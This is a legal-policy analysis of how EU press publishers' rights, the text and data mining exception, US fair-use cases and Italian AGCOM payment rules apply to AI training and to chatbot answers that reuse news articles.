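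Szpunar's reading is compatible with Article 4 of the directive, which contains the mining exception and lists the press publishers' right among the rights it limits. That listing would be odd if mining could never involve the right, but mining covers more than training. A monitoring service that scans newspapers for a client's name also mines text, and it may do so as part of an online service, so its mining could involve the right.

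A newspaper can object to training under ordinary copyright if it holds the rights in its journalists' articles. Copyright also lasts much longer than the press publishers' right, which expires after about two years. Even if training counted as an online use, that right would cover only the newest articles in a collection going back decades. Like Company could not rely on copyright because it claimed none in the articles, which it confirmed at the hearing, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026).

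Copyright owners then face the directive's exception for text and data mining, which it defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. A developer may copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose without permission or payment, unless the rightholder has reserved the use. Szpunar thinks training generally falls within the exception, but *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) cautions that some of his views on such hypothetical questions are provisional. If the judges follow his advice and leave the training questions unanswered, another case will have to settle them.

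Szpunar and some scholars disagree about whether training needs an exception. Szpunar thinks training involves reproduction. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a Google-funded study, that training is not in itself reproduction, because the model encodes statistical patterns rather than fixing protected expression. On their view, an opt-out would have less force, since nobody can reserve a use that the law never restricted. But developers normally copy articles into a dataset before training starts, and that step is hard to describe as anything but reproduction.

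*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two limits on the exception. First, developers may not collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or bypass technical protection. Second, they must respect opt-outs, which must be machine-readable for online material.

Publishers usually opt out through robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can tell specific automated crawlers to stay out of all or part of the site. Szpunar accepts this method, as well as Google-Extended, a setting in the same file for controlling AI uses by Google. Even a sentence in the site's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a new joint robots.txt signal, but Cornelißen points out that it covers only training, so it does not stop a chatbot from fetching articles to answer questions.

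An opt-out's wording can determine whether it works. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court rejected Dutch news publishers' opt-out against the aggregator HowardsHome because they had blocked certain named AI crawlers but not the aggregator's own. A publisher that wants to opt out of all mining should say so in general terms, name the crawlers it knows about, and keep dated copies of the file containing the opt-out. An opt-out probably can't undo training that lawfully took place before it. It also doesn't work against research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mining for scientific research, which have a separate exception.

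A publisher also needs to find out whether developers respected its choice. Szpunar refers to the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of large models to publish a summary of their training data. The summary may show that a developer used a newspaper's site, but probably not which articles the developer copied or when.

The exception may not cover models that memorise their sources. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, in a case about song lyrics in OpenAI's models. According to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), the judgment confirms that the exception can cover training, provided the model does not memorise the works. A newspaper could use the same argument if a model reproduced its articles without fetching them. The newspaper would need examples, which are probably easiest to find among old or widely copied articles.

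### Answers built from news articles

Szpunar does regard fetching articles to generate an answer as an online use, so it falls within the press publishers' right. But not every such use infringes that right, because it protects the way an article is written and not the news it reports.

He sees two ways a chatbot could infringe the right to forbid copying. It could access an article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall or an effective block on scraping, or its answer could reuse the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original.

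Suppose a newspaper reports that a mayor resigned on Tuesday after auditors found €2 million missing. A chatbot may repeat all of that. If the paper instead publishes a long profile of the mayor, and the chatbot follows its structure and imagery with a few words changed, the publisher has a much better case. Rijo notes that Szpunar does not treat paraphrase as safe in itself.

The test leaves out much of the harm that publishers complain about. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reports that online media have lost traffic as AI summaries replace linked search results. But an AI answer that rewords every fact readers wanted may be lawful even if it removes any reason to visit the newspaper. A social network that copies a revealing headline could be more legally exposed than a chatbot that rewords the whole story.

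Bonadio and Guadamuz argue that Article 15 does not cover summaries that paraphrase content within "very short extracts". That defence would add little to Szpunar's test in Italy, where an extract is very short only if people still need to read the article. An answer that infringes on his second ground removes that need, so it could not qualify as very short. The defence would matter more in a country that measured extracts by length, where a two-sentence answer might be exempt even if it replaced the article.

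Like Company's own example shows how hard the claim can be to prove. In July 2023 its site reported that the Hungarian singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. An unknown user later asked Gemini to summarise the article. The summary described a planned pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, and mentioned critics who feared for the dolphins and the environment. None of this was in the article. Szpunar thought the example did not appear to meet his test. Invented details are not copies of a publisher's work, though they can harm a publisher whose name is attached to them.

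A publisher with a better example still has to show that Google, not just the user, is responsible. Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. Cornelißen notes that the opinion does not specify those measures, and suggests instructions against quoting, limits on copied passages and automatic comparison with the original. Szpunar thought Google seemed to have suitable measures in place.

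For the separate right to forbid making an article available to the public, he would generally require the article's expression to be systematically recognisable in answers to questions about it. One striking answer won't prove that. A publisher would do better to ask ordinary news questions many times, save each answer with its date, and compare the wording with its articles. Answers to prompts that name an article and demand its text are weaker evidence of what most users see.

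Google argued that a publisher that leaves its articles open to everyone has implicitly agreed to this use. Szpunar rejected that argument, although he thinks newspapers that post on Facebook do allow it to redistribute those posts in the ordinary way. The two positions are compatible because a newspaper chooses to use Facebook when it posts there, but makes no choice about Gemini by publishing on its own website.

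Reuters called the opinion a setback for Google and said a ruling against the company could force it to pay fees. The legal principle is unwelcome to Google, but the opinion favours the company on training and probably on Like Company's only example. Even if the judges adopt the opinion in full, the Budapest court will still have to decide whether Google infringed anything.

### The American cases

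American law has no press publishers' right, so American newspapers rely mainly on copyright. AI companies respond by claiming fair use. Courts assess that defence by weighing factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. The defence doesn't depend on whether the copyright owner has opted out.

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the training of their models and over answers that allegedly reproduced its articles. In April 2025 a federal judge in New York allowed the main copyright claims to proceed. In November 2025 another New York judge refused to dismiss claims by Condé Nast, *The Atlantic*, *The Guardian* and other publishers against Cohere, a Canadian AI company. The publishers had alleged that Cohere's summaries copied the expression of their articles as well as the facts.

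The Cohere decision is the closer parallel to *Like Company*, because both depend on when a summary of facts becomes a copy of the writing. It is a limited precedent, though, since the judge decided only that the claim was plausible enough to go forward.

In the best-known case against Anthropic, a federal judge in California held in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Szpunar's condition of lawful access makes a similar distinction, so an AI company that takes newspaper articles from pirate archives has a weak position in both the US and the EU. None of these cases can establish what Italy or any other EU country may require a platform to pay.

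### Bargaining power and the Commission's inquiry

A right to refuse is worth money to a publisher only if it can afford to refuse. Szpunar thinks his approach gives publishers a "strong bargaining position", because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news accurately. In the Meta case, he had described publishers as dependent on platforms that do not need news in the same way.

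The contrast makes some sense, because Facebook can fill a feed with family photographs, while a chatbot asked about yesterday's election needs a source. But Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, finds a contradiction within the new opinion. Szpunar acknowledges that Google uses the same bots for search and its chatbot, and that blocking them may affect how a site appears in search results. A publisher that refuses access could therefore lose many of its readers, while the chatbot can use another publisher instead.

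Schrepel counts 34 points in the opinion that make claims about the market, 18 of them without a source. He adds that five competition authorities have examined bargaining between publishers and Google since 2020, and that the opinion cites none of them. He accepts that the missing citations do not make the claims wrong. His more important objection, about search, applies most strongly to Google. It applies less strongly to an AI company without a search engine, which a publisher can block with much less harm to itself. Even against such a company, one local paper has little leverage if ten others have reported the same facts.

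The European Commission is addressing the same problem through competition law. In December 2025 it opened a formal investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode, which put AI-written answers into Google Search. It is examining whether Google pays publishers appropriately for this use, and whether they can refuse it without losing access to search traffic. Such investigations have no legal deadline. If the Commission finds an abuse, it can fine Google and order it to change its conduct.

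An order that let publishers refuse AI uses while staying in Google's search results would make Article 15 more effective in practice. It could also help where copyright does not apply, because a company can abuse its dominance even when each AI answer contains only facts. But the order would bind only Google, and it would not necessarily lead to a price for publishers' content.

Italy's ban on limiting a publisher's visibility during negotiations addresses part of the same problem. If a newspaper asked Google for payment over AI answers and Google then pushed it down the search results, the newspaper could invoke the ban. The ban would help less if the newspaper itself blocked Google's bot and disappeared from search as a result.

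### Whether payment can replace consent

Some governments and reformers want to avoid these negotiations by letting developers use everything and pay afterwards. An Indian government working paper proposed such a system in December 2025. Developers would get a mandatory licence to train on any work they could lawfully access. Rightholders could not refuse, and a central body would collect the royalties.

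Rosati argues that the Meta judgment undermines this idea in the EU. The Court repeated that exclusive rights are preventive, so a state cannot reduce them to a claim for money. She concludes that proposals to allow AI training without rightholders' consent in return for payment are "devoid of legal foundation". She bases this on settled case law as well as Article 15, so her argument extends to ordinary copyright.

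She is right about the limit on national governments, but the passage she quotes concerns what member states may do when they transpose Article 15. The EU legislature, which wrote that article, can amend it.

The EU legislature has replaced consent with payment before. The 2001 copyright directive lets member states allow private copying without permission if rightholders receive fair compensation. The text and data mining exception goes further in one respect, since it requires neither consent nor payment unless the rightholder opts out. The legislature can presumably consider a paid exception for AI as well.

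A compulsory licence would still have to respect the Charter's protection of intellectual property and the EU's international commitments. Under the "three-step test" in copyright treaties, an exception must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably harm the rightholder's interests. Szpunar thinks applying the mining exception to training can pass this test. A compulsory licence might not, because it would remove the opt-out that now protects publishers who want to sell licences themselves. That would harm the market for those licences, though a generous payment might offset some of the loss.

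The answer therefore depends on who makes the law and what the payment replaces.

| Proposal | A member state acting alone | The EU legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Replace publishers' power to refuse online uses with a payment | Not allowed under the Meta judgment | Possible by amendment, within the Charter and the treaties |
| Charge for training that the mining exception already permits | Doubtful | Possible by amendment |
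| Give authors a payment in addition to the licence | Allowed in principle, in Szpunar's view | Possible |

A national charge for AI training is legally doubtful because the directive's preamble says member states should not provide compensation for uses under its text and data mining exceptions. A government could argue that this does not apply to commercial developers, since the preamble's reasoning concerns scientific research, but it would be taking a considerable legal risk.

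The last row draws on the Belgian case. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Szpunar accepted separate payments to authors and performers in principle in that case. His reasoning could help a state that wanted journalists to receive a direct share of AI licence fees. Such a payment would leave consent in place, so Rosati's objection wouldn't apply.

Rosati's argument also has less effect on training if Szpunar is right about the mining exception. A rightholder who has not opted out currently cannot refuse training within the exception, so a charge for that training would bring in money without removing any power to consent. Rosati wrote in May, six months before Szpunar gave his opinion.

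### Statutory payment or licences

One argument for a statutory payment is that a developer may train on millions of articles, and negotiating with every owner could cost more than most of the articles are worth. Szpunar acknowledges that individual licences involve considerable cost and that a general tariff may have advantages where that cost is high. A tariff would also pay small publishers that large AI companies have little reason to negotiate with, and it could cover past training, which an opt-out cannot reverse.

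Its main weakness is that someone has to set the price and divide the money. AGCOM needed almost two years to set one platform's payment to one publishing group for a single year. A flat fee would be quicker, but it might pay the same for original reporting as for rewritten press releases, and publishers that object to AI on principle would have no way to keep their work out.

Licensing preserves that choice and lets prices vary. Szpunar observed that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce the income from it. Meta's agreements with Reuters, News Corp and *Le Monde* show that AI companies will pay for some material. The drawback, also evident in these agreements, is that companies choose partners that are large or hard to replace, and the terms seldom become public.

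The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, from a group of copyright scholars, warns that a rash decision in *Like Company* could push Europe towards a licensing economy dominated by non-European multinationals, without settling whether creators consent or how they share the revenue. This is a fair criticism of relying on licences alone, because a deal between Google and a newspaper group might leave little for the reporter. Article 15 gives authors an appropriate share of what publishers earn from online uses, but if training is not an online use, that guarantee doesn't cover licence fees for it.

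The European Parliament has leaned towards licensing. In a March 2026 resolution, it asked for more transparency about the works used in training and for fair payment to rightholders, but rejected a global licence that would let developers train on everything for a flat fee. The resolution is not binding. Only the Commission can propose changes to the directive, and the Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree to them.

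A collective payment may be the better choice for past training, because developers have already copied the works and individual negotiations would be slow and expensive. Licences are more practical for articles that a chatbot fetches today, because the provider can identify what it fetched and the publisher can still refuse.

### Applying the Italian method to an AI service

If a chatbot's answers need a licence, an Italian publisher could ask for negotiations under Article 43-bis and then go to AGCOM. Parts of AGCOM's method would suit chatbots better than they suited Facebook, but the formula would need changes.

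| Part of the method | Answers using fetched articles | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of data | Good fit | Partial fit, because records may not match single articles to revenue |
| Advertising revenue as the base | Works only if the service sells advertising | Poor fit |
| Deduction of redirect revenue | Works for visits through links in the answers | Usually nothing to deduct |
| Rate of up to 70% | Needs fresh evidence | Needs fresh evidence |

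The disclosure duty is the easiest part of the ruling to apply to chatbots. Meta said it could not connect its advertising revenue with particular articles, but a chatbot provider can log which pages it fetched for each answer, how often it cited them and how many users clicked through. These figures meet the Court's requirement that any data a company must hand over bear directly on the price. A request for the model's internal workings, or for every user's conversations, would be much harder to justify.

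The provider would also have to separate answers that reuse an article's expression from those that report only facts, since it owes nothing for the latter. It can't do this from logs alone, but the two sides could compare a random sample of answers with the source articles and apply the result to the rest. This is roughly what AGCOM failed to do with Facebook's link previews.

The revenue base is the biggest obstacle. AGCOM's formula for platforms starts with advertising revenue, so a chatbot provider that earns only subscription revenue would owe nothing, however many articles it copied. To charge such a provider, AGCOM would have to include subscription revenue, and the provider might object that the statute mentions only advertising revenue. The regulation already uses a wider base for media monitoring firms, which pay a percentage of their turnover from monitoring services.

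Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot earns €200 million a year from Italian subscribers. Uses of news that require a licence account for 5% of its answers, and one publisher's articles account for a tenth of those uses, so the publisher's share of revenue is €1 million. The publisher also earns €100,000 from readers the chatbot sends to its site. If AGCOM deducts that amount and applies the 62% rate from the GEDI case, the payment is €558,000. Under the 8% minimum for media monitoring, with no deduction, it would be €80,000.

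The result differs sevenfold depending on which comparison AGCOM chooses. A chatbot resembles a social network in serving the general public, but it resembles a monitoring service when it summarizes many newspapers for a paying customer. Counting answers is also a crude way to measure what news adds to revenue. Someone may subscribe mainly for help with programming and ask about the news out of habit, in which case a 5% share of answers overstates the contribution of news.

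Redirect revenue could change quickly. Visits from AI platforms rose 357% in a year, to 1.13 billion in June 2025, according to an advertising industry framework cited by PPC Land. More visits would reduce the payment under the Italian formula. The visit figures do not show how many visits publishers lost because users were satisfied with the AI's answer, and the formula does not adjust for those losses.

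Most of the criteria for the rate would still apply. AGCOM could still consider a publisher's journalists, audience, age and investment, and could replace views on Facebook with the number of AI answers that use the publisher's articles. The discount for a platform's investment in news technology might become valuable, since an AI company could try to claim it for what it spends on finding and citing reliable articles.

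The 70% cap would be harder to defend, because AGCOM based it partly on existing deals with platforms. Generating an answer can also cost much more than displaying a link preview. If computing and other costs took half of the €1 million in the example, a provider that paid €558,000 would lose €58,000 on that publisher's articles. It could then avoid both the loss and needing a licence by instructing the chatbot to report only the facts.

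For training, the formula fails at an earlier step because a model may generate revenue for years, and no one can say how much of a subscription comes from one article among millions. A price per article or a negotiated annual fee would be easier to work out, but AGCOM would need a new legal basis to set either if training is not an online use.
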